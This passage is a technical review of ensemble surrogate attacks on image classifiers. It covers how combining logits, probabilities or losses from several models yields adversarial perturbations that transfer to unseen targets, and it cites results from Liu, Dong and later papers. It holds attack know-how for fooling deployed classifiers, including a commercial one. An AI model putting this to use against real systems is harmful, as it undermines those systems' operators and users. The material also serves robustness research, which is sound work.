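# Ensemble surrogate attacks: combining and weighting several models to craft transferable adversarial examples

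## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the first ensemble attacks

An ensemble surrogate attack is a way to make an image classifier give a wrong answer without access to its inner workings. The attacker collects several other classifiers whose parameters are accessible, computes one small change to an image that misleads most or all of them, and relies on the same change to mislead the target. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2016, partly because they threaten systems already in use and partly because developers can use them to test a model before releasing it. Much of the research concerns how to combine the classifiers and how much weight to give each.

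### The terms

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term *adversarial example* for an image that differs from a correctly classified one by a barely perceptible change, called the *perturbation*, but is misclassified. Because an unlimited change could trivially fool a classifier, most later papers set a *perturbation budget*, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budgets are 16/255 and the stricter 8/255.

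An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a *targeted attack* succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, called the *target class*. The difference is large on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model mistakes one breed of sled dog for another, while a targeted attack might have to make the model label the dog as an aeroplane.

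A *surrogate model* is a model whose parameters the attacker can read and whose gradients the attacker uses to craft the perturbation. The *target model*, which some papers call the victim, is the unseen model the perturbation is meant to fool. Untargeted attacks also have a target model, since the term is unrelated to the target class. *Transferability* is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues already had evidence of it from small networks trained on handwritten digits. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with layers of 100 units. The second network made no errors on the same digits under stronger random noise.

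Researchers usually own every model in their experiments, so they have to simulate the attacker's ignorance. They set one model aside, build the perturbation on the rest, and only then test it on the *held-out target*. Success against the surrogates themselves does not measure transfer. The usual score is the *attack success rate*, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, define for N adversarial examples as

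$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right],$$

where f is the target model, y_i the true label of image i, and the bracket counts 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes that f returns the target class.

### What the attacker differentiates

A classifier turns an image x into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label y:

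$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad J(x,y) = -\log p_y .$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower J, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise J. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of J with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation computes this gradient in one pass but requires the model's parameters, so an attacker without them needs surrogates.

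Two families of classifier appear throughout the literature. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each unit in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, which widens gradually in later layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Its self-attention layers can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn nearly all the spatial relations between patches from data. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) measured how far apart the related patches lie and found a mixture of short and long distances even in the lowest layers. Ensemble attacks predate vision transformers, so the early results concern only CNNs.

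### The fast gradient sign family

Why should a change of a few units per pixel matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. Let its weight vector w have n entries of average size m. If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output rises by εmn. The budget ε stays fixed while the effect grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient standing in for the weights. The result was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step:

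$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget.

A network is only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

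$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right)\right\}.$$

Here α is the step size. The clipping function moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the ε limit, and keeps it within the valid range. A targeted attack replaces y with the target class y* and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss for the target class.

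I-FGSM defeats the surrogate almost every time but transfers badly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, showed the trade on two related CNNs, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target. Going from one step to ten raised success on the surrogate from 72.3% to 100% and lowered it on the target from 28.2% to 22.8%. Their explanation was overfitting: the greedy steps run into a local maximum of the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate. Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along that:

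$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\left\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\right\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\},$$

with g starting at zero. The division by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, because their magnitudes vary a good deal. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives. Transfer peaked near μ = 1, where g is simply the sum of all normalised gradients so far. With that setting, ten steps and a budget of 16, success on Inception v4 rose to 48.8% and the surrogate still fell every time.

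These settings became the convention, and Wang and colleagues use nearly the same ones in 2026: a budget of 16/255, ten steps, and MI-FGSM as the default base for ensemble attacks. They retested the three attacks with a single surrogate, the CNN ResNet-50, and found the same ranking but a smaller lead for MI-FGSM. Against VGG-16, another CNN, FGSM succeeded in 54.6% of cases, I-FGSM in 36.5% and MI-FGSM in 57.9%. Against a ViT, the rates were 11.9%, 7.5% and 14.5%. Adding momentum therefore more than makes up for the success rate lost by iterating, but on its own it still fails in most cases against a different kind of model.

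Ensemble methods generally keep these updates but replace the single model's gradient with some combination drawn from several models.

### Liu and colleagues, 2016

The first such attack slightly predates MI-FGSM. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, presented at ICLR 2017, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still transfer on large networks and on ImageNet, since earlier studies had mostly used small datasets such as handwritten digits. They used five CNNs, namely VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share one design at three depths. They selected 100 images from the ImageNet validation set that all five models classified correctly, so that any misclassification would come from the attack. For each image, they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one.

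Untargeted examples crafted on one surrogate already transferred well to other networks. Targeted examples made the surrogate return the target class every time, but the other networks did so in only 0 to 4% of cases.

The authors then guessed that an image which misleads several models is likelier to mislead one more. They averaged the surrogates' probabilities and searched for an image x* to which the average assigns the target class:

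$$\min_{x^{*}} \; -\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_k(y^{*} \mid x^{*})\right) + \lambda \, d(x,x^{*}).$$

Here p_k is the probability from surrogate k, the w_k are *ensemble weights* that sum to one (they used equal weights), and d measures the distance from the original image. They set λ to zero, so the objective did not penalise large changes, and the learning rate and number of steps determined how far the image moved. They ran Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, for 100 iterations. At each iteration they computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates and added the sum of the updates to the image. They held out each network in turn as the target.

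They measured perturbation size by root mean square deviation (RMSD) on the 0–255 scale, a kind of average change per pixel value. The one-surrogate columns below give the range over the four possible surrogates.

| Held-out model | Targeted success, one surrogate (RMSD about 23) | Targeted success, one surrogate (RMSD about 31) | Targeted success, four surrogates (RMSD about 30) | Accuracy left after untargeted attack, one surrogate (RMSD about 23) | Accuracy left after untargeted attack, four surrogates (RMSD about 17) |
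|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 1–5% | 38% | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 1–2% | 43% | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 46% | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 1–2% | 24% | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 0–1% | 11% | 5–18% | 5% |

With the ensemble, targeted labels that had hardly ever transferred did so in 11 to 46% of cases. Part of this gain may come from greater distortion, since the targeted ensemble images had an RMSD of about 30, compared with 23 for the single-surrogate images. Distortion alone cannot explain much of the gain, because in an additional run with one surrogate and an RMSD of about 31, success on the other networks stayed between 0 and 5%. These figures do not show how well the ensemble would have done at an RMSD of 23.

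The untargeted result is clearer because the ensemble attacks did better than the single-surrogate ones with smaller perturbations. They reduced accuracy on the held-out network to 6% or less. Liu and colleagues compare this with a minimum of 12% for all their single-surrogate attacks, which slightly overstates the contrast because their own results include a case of 5%, from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet. Noise alone does not explain these drops, since random noise with an RMSD near 24 left the five networks with accuracies between 67 and 86%.

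The three ResNets were also the easiest held-out targets for targeted attacks, and each was attacked with examples crafted on an ensemble that included the other two. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar model among their surrogates, and targeted attacks on them succeeded about half as often or less. Architectural similarity is a natural explanation, but the study did not isolate its effect. The untargeted results with a single surrogate fit this explanation less well, since examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples made on ResNet-152 did.

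The attack did not need to fool every surrogate in order to transfer. The surrogates returned the target class in 63 to 99% of cases, with VGG-16 doing so most often. The average probability of the target class can be high even when one surrogate still predicts another class, and the gradient of that average gives more weight to surrogates that already lean towards the target class.

The ensemble attacks needed an iterative search to work well. When Liu and colleagues used one-step gradient methods on the same ensembles, targeted attacks succeeded 1% of the time or less on every network, including the surrogates. Untargeted one-step attacks left the held-out network with 19 to 26% accuracy, far higher than the iterative attack did at about the same distortion.

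The last test used Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier. By the researchers' own subjective judgement, its labels were close to the target class for 18% of the examples made with the ensemble and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

These results are dated and cannot be compared directly with success rates from later papers. The test used 100 images, so each percentage point is a single image, and the networks date from 2014 and 2015. The perturbations were also larger than is now allowed. The present convention limits the change in any pixel value to 16, so the RMSD cannot exceed 16, but the untargeted ensemble images had an RMSD of about 17 and the targeted ones had nearly twice the limit.

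### Gradients at right angles, boundaries in line

Liu and colleagues also looked for a geometric reason why adversarial examples transfer, and found two results that seem at first to conflict.

They computed the gradient of each network at each of the 100 images and took the cosine of the angle between every pair of networks' gradients. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The averages lay between 0.01 and 0.04, and even two ResNets reached no more than 0.04. The directions that raise each network's loss fastest are therefore nearly orthogonal, and averaging the gradients weakens the effect of each. The gradients still appear slightly related, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, and the measured averages are several times larger.

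The paper also compared the networks' *decision boundaries*, the surfaces at which a model's label changes. It plotted a plane through one photograph, of an anemone fish, with the gradient of VGG-16 along one axis and a random direction along the other, and marked the region in which each network still gave the right label. The five outlines matched closely. All were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so moving along that gradient took the image out of the other four networks' correct regions sooner than moving in the random direction did. This is compatible with the small cosines, because a gradient describes the slope of the loss at the original image, while the boundary lies some distance away, and even a slight shared component can add up over that distance.

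The same plane suggests why one-step targeted attacks failed. Across the whole plane, each network assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, and a one-step attack searches only a single line. If that line doesn't pass through the target class, no step length will reach it.

VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region, where it alone gave a wrong label. An adversarial example that lands in such a hole fools only VGG-16. Dong and colleagues later used holes of this kind to explain why plain iterative attacks transfer poorly.

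For the targeted case, a second plane follows the perturbation from an ensemble without ResNet-101. The regions in which the four surrogates predict the target class overlap almost completely. ResNet-101's region has nearly the same centre but is much smaller. This plot covers only one image, but it fits the success rates, since a perturbation near the middle of the surrogates' common region can also fall inside the held-out model's smaller region, while one near the edge will miss it.

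## Where to combine the models: probabilities, logits or losses

A classifier turns an image into logits and the logits into probabilities, and the loss is computed from the probability of one class. An attacker with several surrogate models has to combine their calculations before taking a gradient, and can do so at the logits, the probabilities or the losses. This choice determines how much each model contributes to the gradient.

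### Three objectives and their gradients

Let surrogate k give class c the logit z_{k,c} and the probability p_{k,c}, let J_k be its cross-entropy loss for the label y, and let w_k be its ensemble weight. The rule that Liu and colleagues used is *probability fusion*, which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Dong and colleagues added *logit fusion*, which averages the logits and applies one softmax to the result, and *loss fusion*, which averages the finished losses:

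$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,y}, \qquad J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k z_k\Big)_y, \qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_{k,y}.$$

An untargeted attack raises the chosen objective. A targeted attack puts the target class in place of y and lowers it.

Loss fusion has the simplest gradient, the weighted average of the separate ones:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k \nabla_x J_k .$$

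For probability fusion, the chain rule gives the averaged gradient of the probabilities divided by the averaged probability. Since the gradient of p_{k,y} equals −p_{k,y} times the gradient of J_k, the result is again a weighted average of the separate gradients, but with different weights:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{prob}} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}}\, \nabla_x J_k .$$

Each ensemble weight is multiplied by the probability that its surrogate assigns to class y, and the products are rescaled to sum to one. A surrogate that assigns almost no probability to class y therefore has almost no effect on the direction of the attack.

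Logit fusion works differently. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the *softmax error*: the probability of that class, minus one if the class is y. Logit fusion computes this error once, from the fused probabilities q, and sends it back through every surrogate:

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{logit}} = \sum_k w_k \sum_c \left(q_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\right) \nabla_x z_{k,c} .$$

Loss fusion has the same formula with p_{k,c} in place of q_c, so each surrogate has its own error. With a thousand classes, this also affects which wrong classes an untargeted attack favours. Loss fusion pushes each surrogate mainly towards the wrong class to which it already assigns the highest probability, and this class may differ between surrogates, whereas logit fusion pushes them all towards the same wrong classes.

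The two objectives are also related by an identity. The softmax of averaged logits is the geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, from which it follows that

$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_c \prod_k p_{k,c}^{\,w_k} .$$

The last term is zero when the surrogates give identical probabilities and negative when they disagree. An untargeted attack raises the fused-logit loss, so it gains by making the surrogates agree as well as by raising their average loss. A targeted attack lowers the same loss, so disagreement helps it. This effect disappears as every surrogate's probability for the target class approaches one, because the term then approaches zero.

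### Two surrogates, one of them nearly fooled

An example with two equally weighted surrogates and two classes shows how far the gradients differ. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99, while model B is at its decision boundary and gives it 0.5. Each model's *margin* m is its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class, so the margins are about 4.6 and 0. The derivative of the fused objective with respect to a model's margin measures how strongly the attack acts on that model.

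For loss fusion, the size of the derivative is w(1 − p). For probability fusion, it is wp(1 − p) divided by the average probability, here 0.745. For logit fusion, the average margin of 2.3 gives a fused probability q of 0.909. The size of the derivative is then w(1 − q) for both models.

With two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks seek the same outcome but optimise different quantities. The untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, while the targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong class, to which model A assigns a probability of 0.01 and model B assigns 0.5.

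| Fusion rule | Untargeted: push on A | Untargeted: push on B | Targeted: push on A | Targeted: push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Probability | 0.007 | 0.168 | 0.019 | 0.490 |
| Logit | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.454 | 0.454 |

In the untargeted case, A is the model that still needs to be fooled, but loss fusion gives its margin gradient only a fiftieth of the weight that B's receives. Loss fusion weights the models' loss gradients equally, but the cross-entropy is nearly flat where the true class has a probability close to one, so a confident model has a very small loss gradient. The sign function in FGSM and its successors discards the overall size of the combined gradient, so only the ratio between the two models' weights matters. Where the models' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the update follows A only if A's margin is about fifty times more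 sensitive to that pixel than B's.

The imbalance gets worse as the attack proceeds. Once B's true-class probability has fallen to 0.01, the derivative under loss fusion is 99 times as large for B as for A, although B already gives the wrong label. Probability fusion starts out almost as unbalanced, at about 25 to 1, but the ratio shrinks as B's probability falls. The two derivatives are equal when B reaches 0.01, and below that A's is larger. This happens because the factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a thoroughly fooled model contributes little to the gradient, as does a confident one.

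In a targeted attack, loss fusion favors A instead of B. The loss for the target class is steepest where that class has little probability, so A has twice as much influence as B. Probability fusion still favors B by 25 to 1. Only logit fusion gives the two models equal influence in both kinds of attack.

### What the fused objective does not require

This asymmetry is relevant to a finding by Liu and colleagues, whose targeted images did not always fool the surrogates themselves. They explained that the objective gives "no direct supervision" to mislead any individual model. For example, suppose that three of four surrogates are certain of the target class and the fourth gives it a probability of 0.0001. The average probability is 0.75 and the loss on that average is only 0.29, so the attacker has little left to gain from fooling the fourth model. Averaging the four models' losses instead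 gives 2.3, and this value keeps growing as the fourth model's probability shrinks.

Liu and colleagues, however, summed a separate Adam update for each surrogate, which is closer to giving each surrogate an equal step than to pure probability fusion. For each pixel value, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so multiplying a gradient by a constant hardly changes the update. Adam therefore largely cancels the factors by which probability fusion favours some surrogates over others, except where those factors change quickly from one step to the next.

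Their untargeted attack also departed from the formulas above by using log(1 − p) for the true class instead of the cross-entropy. Applying this loss to the averaged probability changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the relative push on the surrogates stays the same.

### The comparison on four convolutional networks

Dong and colleagues compared the three rules using four normally trained CNNs (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the models classified correctly. They held out each network in turn and ran untargeted attacks on the other three with equal weights, a budget of 16 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps. The table gives MI-FGSM's success rates on the held-out network, along with the best result from any one of the three surrogates in their single-model experiments.

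| Held-out target | Best single surrogate | Loss fusion | Probability fusion | Logit fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Logit fusion came first on every held-out target with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. With MI-FGSM, it led probability fusion by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points and loss fusion by 4.4 to 8.7. The smallest of these gaps is 26 images out of 1,000, which would be weak evidence alone, but logit fusion came first in all twelve comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, since they share images and models. Loss fusion came last in every comparison except I-FGSM against Inception v3, where it beat probability fusion by 0.4 points.

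The order fits the untargeted half of the worked example, in which loss fusion treats the models most unequally and logit fusion most equally. Results on the surrogates mostly fit too. With I-FGSM, success against the surrogate ensemble was between 99.5 and 99.8% for logit fusion and between 93.8 and 98.2% for loss fusion, as one would expect if loss fusion fails to fool some of the models. But the paper reports only one figure for the whole ensemble, so it does not show which surrogates were fooled. With ResNet-152 held out, probability fusion beat logit fusion on the surrogates by 0.3 points with I-FGSM and 0.2 with MI-FGSM, so the paper's claim that logit fusion won consistently on both the surrogates and the held-out targets is not quite right.

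Dong and colleagues gave a different reason for preferring logits. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so logits preserve detail that probabilities compress. If a two-class model's probability for one class falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the difference between its logits halves from 9.2 to 4.6. An attack's progress of this kind therefore shows clearly in the averaged logits but hardly at all in the averaged probability. They did not test this explanation separately, and it is compatible with the explanation based on gradients.

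Using three surrogates instead of one mattered more than the rule for combining them. Even loss fusion beat the best single surrogate by 10 to 16 points, while switching from the worst rule to the best added at most 8.7 points.

The researchers also tested models trained to resist attack. *Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, and *ensemble adversarial training* takes some of those examples from other models. The researchers added three networks trained with the ensemble method, held out each in turn, and attacked the remaining six with logit fusion, equal weights and 20 steps. MI-FGSM succeeded against the held-out networks in 37.6, 40.3 and 23.3% of cases, compared with at most 26.1, 21.7 and 15.7% when using a single normally trained surrogate. The six surrogates always included the other two ensemble adversarially trained networks, so the gain may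 come as much from having similar models in the ensemble as from having more of them.

### The winning competition entry

The same team entered its method in a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, and won both attack tracks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images. They drew the budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. An attack's score was the share of image-defence pairs on which it succeeded.

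The untargeted entry used MI-FGSM with logit fusion on eight models. Seven of them, four normally trained and three with ensemble adversarial training, each had a weight of 1/7.25, or about 0.138. The eighth, an Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training, had a quarter of that. The entry won in a field of 91 with a score of 78.2%, against 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The runner-up scored 77.7%, but its lowest success rate against any defence was much higher, at 34.1% compared with 13.6% for the winner.

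For the targeted track, the team used different ensembles for different budgets:

| Model | Weight, budget below 8 | Weight, budget of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 2/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training (two versions) | – | 1/11 each |

These weights come from the competition report, since the team's paper lists only four numbers for the five models. The entry also replaced the sign update with a finer one that moves each pixel value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 steps. The entry scored 40.2%, compared with 36.9% for the runner-up and 20.0% for the baseline.

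That score is weak evidence of transfer. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed directly at several commonly used models. This would help against any defence built on one of them. The organisers had supplied the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training as a baseline defence, which may be why the team gave it so much weight. Neither account explains the weights, compares them with equal ones, or compares logit fusion with another rule under the competition's conditions. The victory shows that an ensemble with logit fusion was competitive in 2017, but not that the fusion rule or the weights were responsible.

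### When one model's numbers are larger

In the worked example, logit fusion gave both margins equal weight. But the attacker changes pixels, and a margin that is more sensitive to pixel changes contributes a larger gradient. Equal influence therefore depends on the surrogates having logits of similar size, which their training doesn't guarantee.

Averaging logits can lead to *scale imbalance*, where one surrogate dominates the combination because its logits are larger, whatever ensemble weight the attacker has assigned to it. For example, multiplying all the logits of one surrogate by ten leaves its predicted labels unchanged but moves its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Averaging these logits equally with those of a second model gives the same fused label as averaging the original logits with weights of 10/11 and 1/11. The second model's prediction can then change completely without changing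 the fused prediction.

Loss fusion is also vulnerable, though less obviously. The surrogate has almost no influence on an untargeted attack until its label flips, and then it dominates the other models. When its original margin is 1, so that it favours the true class, its loss before weighting has a derivative of 0.27 with respect to that margin. The multiplication by ten reduces the derivative to 0.0005. When the original margin is −1, the same multiplication raises the derivative from 0.73 to 10.

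Losses can also differ in size between models. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) points out that classifiers share the cross-entropy loss and usually produce similar values, so this is a smaller problem among classifiers than among object detectors.

The remedy that suggests itself is to bring each gradient to the same length before averaging:

$$g = \sum_k w_k \frac{\nabla_x J_k}{\left\|\nabla_x J_k\right\|} .$$

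MI-FGSM already includes a division of this kind, but ensemble attacks normally apply it after the fusion. It then puts successive steps on the same scale but does not make the surrogates within each step any more equal.

Normalising each model's gradient removes the scale imbalance and also the difference between loss fusion and probability fusion. For each surrogate, the two rules use multiples of the same gradient, and the division cancels the multiple, so the ratios of 50 to 1 and 25 to 1 in the worked example disappear. Logit fusion would also give the same result with two classes, but with more classes it keeps its shared softmax error and so gives a different direction. The drawback of normalisation is that a very confident surrogate now has as much influence as any other, even though its gradient may be tiny and mostly irrelevant to its decision.

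Most such corrections come from work on problems other than transferring attacks between ImageNet classifiers. *TREND* (2020) examines the robustness of ensembles on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and introduces the term "gradient domination" for when one member determines the average gradient. One of its attacks averages only the signs of the members' gradients. A stricter version uses only the pixel values where all the signs agree. Both attacks target the ensemble itself, so their success is not evidence that they transfer to an unseen model.

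*LEAT* (2023) perturbs images to spoil the output of deepfake generators. It also argues that averaging losses, or gradients of unequal size, mainly disrupts the most vulnerable generator and leaves the others working. It attributes its ability to disrupt several generators at once to its normalised gradient. The benefit may well be smaller for an ensemble of classifiers, because classifiers differ less in output and loss than generators do.

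### One model at a time

An attacker can also avoid combining models within a step by using one surrogate per iteration and switching to another in the next. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on unseen models, describes this as a *longitudinal* ensemble. With four surrogates, ten steps take ten gradient computations, compared with forty for a parallel attack that uses all four at every step.

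Using one surrogate per step with MI-FGSM also removes the differences in gradient size, because MI-FGSM normalises the gradient at each step. With the usual decay factor of 1, each step's normalised gradient then has equal weight in the running sum, whichever surrogate it came from. Unlike per-model normalisation in parallel, which computes all the surrogates' gradients at the same image, this method computes them at successive points on the attack's path.

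Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, compared the sequential attack with all three fusion rules. Their surrogates were four CNNs (ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet), and the held-out targets were two other CNNs (VGG-19 and ResNeXt-50) and two vision transformers (ViT and Swin). They used untargeted MI-FGSM with ten iterations and a budget of 16/255. The best fusion rule succeeded in 82.3% of cases, and the other two in 72.4% and 73.5%. Attacking the models in sequence succeeded in 85.2%, and shuffling their order at random during the attack raised this to 87.8%.

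If each iteration involved a single surrogate, as in the definition above, the sequential attack won with a quarter of the gradient computations. The gap between the best fusion rule and the next is nearly nine points, wider than the one Dong and colleagues found, so the choice of rule still seems important with newer surrogates. The comparison gives one success rate for the four targets together, so it doesn't show whether the ranking is the same for CNNs and transformers.

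### A contrary result, and present practice

In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) dispute the advantage of logits. They adopted loss fusion after finding in their tests that it had a "similar or even higher" success rate than combining probabilities or logits. They also value its generality, since it works for any task in which the models have a loss, including tasks without class probabilities or logits.

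Their conditions differed from those of Dong and colleagues in nearly every respect. The attacks were targeted, and in targeted attacks the gradient under loss fusion comes mostly from the surrogates not yet fooled. The test used 100 images and 20 surrogates, including one vision transformer. The target was VGG-19, which is closely related to two of the surrogates. The attack also queried the target and adjusted the ensemble weights based on its outputs, so the result reflects both the fusion rule and the weight search.

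The loss function was probably important as well. Cai and colleagues mainly used a *margin loss* in place of the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(z,y^{*}) = \max\left(\max_{j \neq y^{*}} z_j - z_{y^{*}},\; -\kappa\right).$$

This loss is the highest other logit minus the target logit. It falls at a constant rate as the target logit rises, and stops falling once the target class leads by κ. With loss fusion, the gradient is therefore equally strong on the logits of every surrogate where the target class does not yet lead by κ, and zero on the rest. Logit fusion with the same loss stops as soon as the target class leads by κ in the averaged logits, even if it does not lead in some surrogates. The finding is therefore consistent with the earlier one, and suggests that the best place to combine the models depends on the kind of attack and on the loss.

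A direct test of that would compare all three rules in targeted and untargeted attacks, with CNNs and transformers among both the surrogates and the targets. No such comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Researchers generally choose a rule and move on to their own proposal. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) gives the formula for averaging losses but adopts logit fusion for its "simplicity and effectiveness". *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) averages the logits of two surrogates at a time with equal weights, choosing them from Inception v3, Inception v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. All four are CNNs that predate the comparison by Dong and colleagues. The case for logits as the default is still strongest in the setting that comparison tested, untargeted attacks with cross-entropy on CNNs.

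## Why fooling several models helps against an unseen one

All the fusion rules rely on a guess by Liu and colleagues that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The usual argument for this, which goes back to Dong and colleagues, is an analogy with training a model. An ensemble attack fits an image's pixels to a sample of models so that the image will fool a new model, just as training fits a model's parameters to a sample of images so that the model will work on new images. On this view, transferability is a kind of generalisation, and more surrogates should help for the same reason that more training data does.

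### The argument and its premises

If the attacker's surrogates and the target are drawn from the same population of classifiers, a perturbation that fools nearly every surrogate should fool nearly the whole population, and so probably the target. This holds only if the surrogates are representative of that population and independent of one another, and if the attack has not exploited peculiarities of those few models.

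Even when all of this holds, fooling a few models is weak evidence that a perturbation will fool most others. Suppose someone picks a perturbation before looking at any model, and it fools four out of four independently drawn classifiers. A perturbation that fools only 47% of the population of classifiers would do this about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence the four successes rule out only rates below 47%. Twenty successes out of twenty would rule out rates below 86%. An attacker's evidence is weaker still, because the attack adjusts 150,528 pixel values specifically to fool the models it is tested on. Dong and colleagues saw this overfitting in I-FGSM.

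Attackers usually download their surrogates from public repositories, so they don't get a random sample of models. Most image classifiers there were trained on ImageNet with similar recipes, and many are variants of a few designs. The target may belong to none of these families. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a CNN as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled another CNN about four times as often as it fooled a ViT. Training data can matter as much as design. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) made targeted perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VGG-19 returned the target class in 71.3% of cases, but another ResNet-50, trained on a stylised ImageNet that favours shape over texture, did so in only 24.2%.

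The assumption that the surrogates are independent is just as doubtful. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids it because classifiers for similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same difficult ones wrong. Whether this hurts the attacker depends on the target. Two networks trained on ImageNet with the same recipe but different random initializations are independent draws from the population of networks that recipe produces. Whatever the surrogates have in common helps the attack if the target comes from the same recipe. If it doesn't, the attacker has repeatedly sampled only a small part of a wider population.

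In the extreme case, an ensemble consists of 64 copies of one network. Every copy has the same loss, so the average loss and its gradient are those of a single copy. The attack therefore produces the same perturbation as it would with one surrogate, but takes 64 times the computation if the attacker runs every copy. A theory that explains an ensemble's benefit by its size must avoid counting duplicates as additional models.

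### Transferability error

Yao and colleagues turned the analogy into a theorem. For an image x with true label y, they compare the average loss over the whole population of models with the average over the N surrogates:

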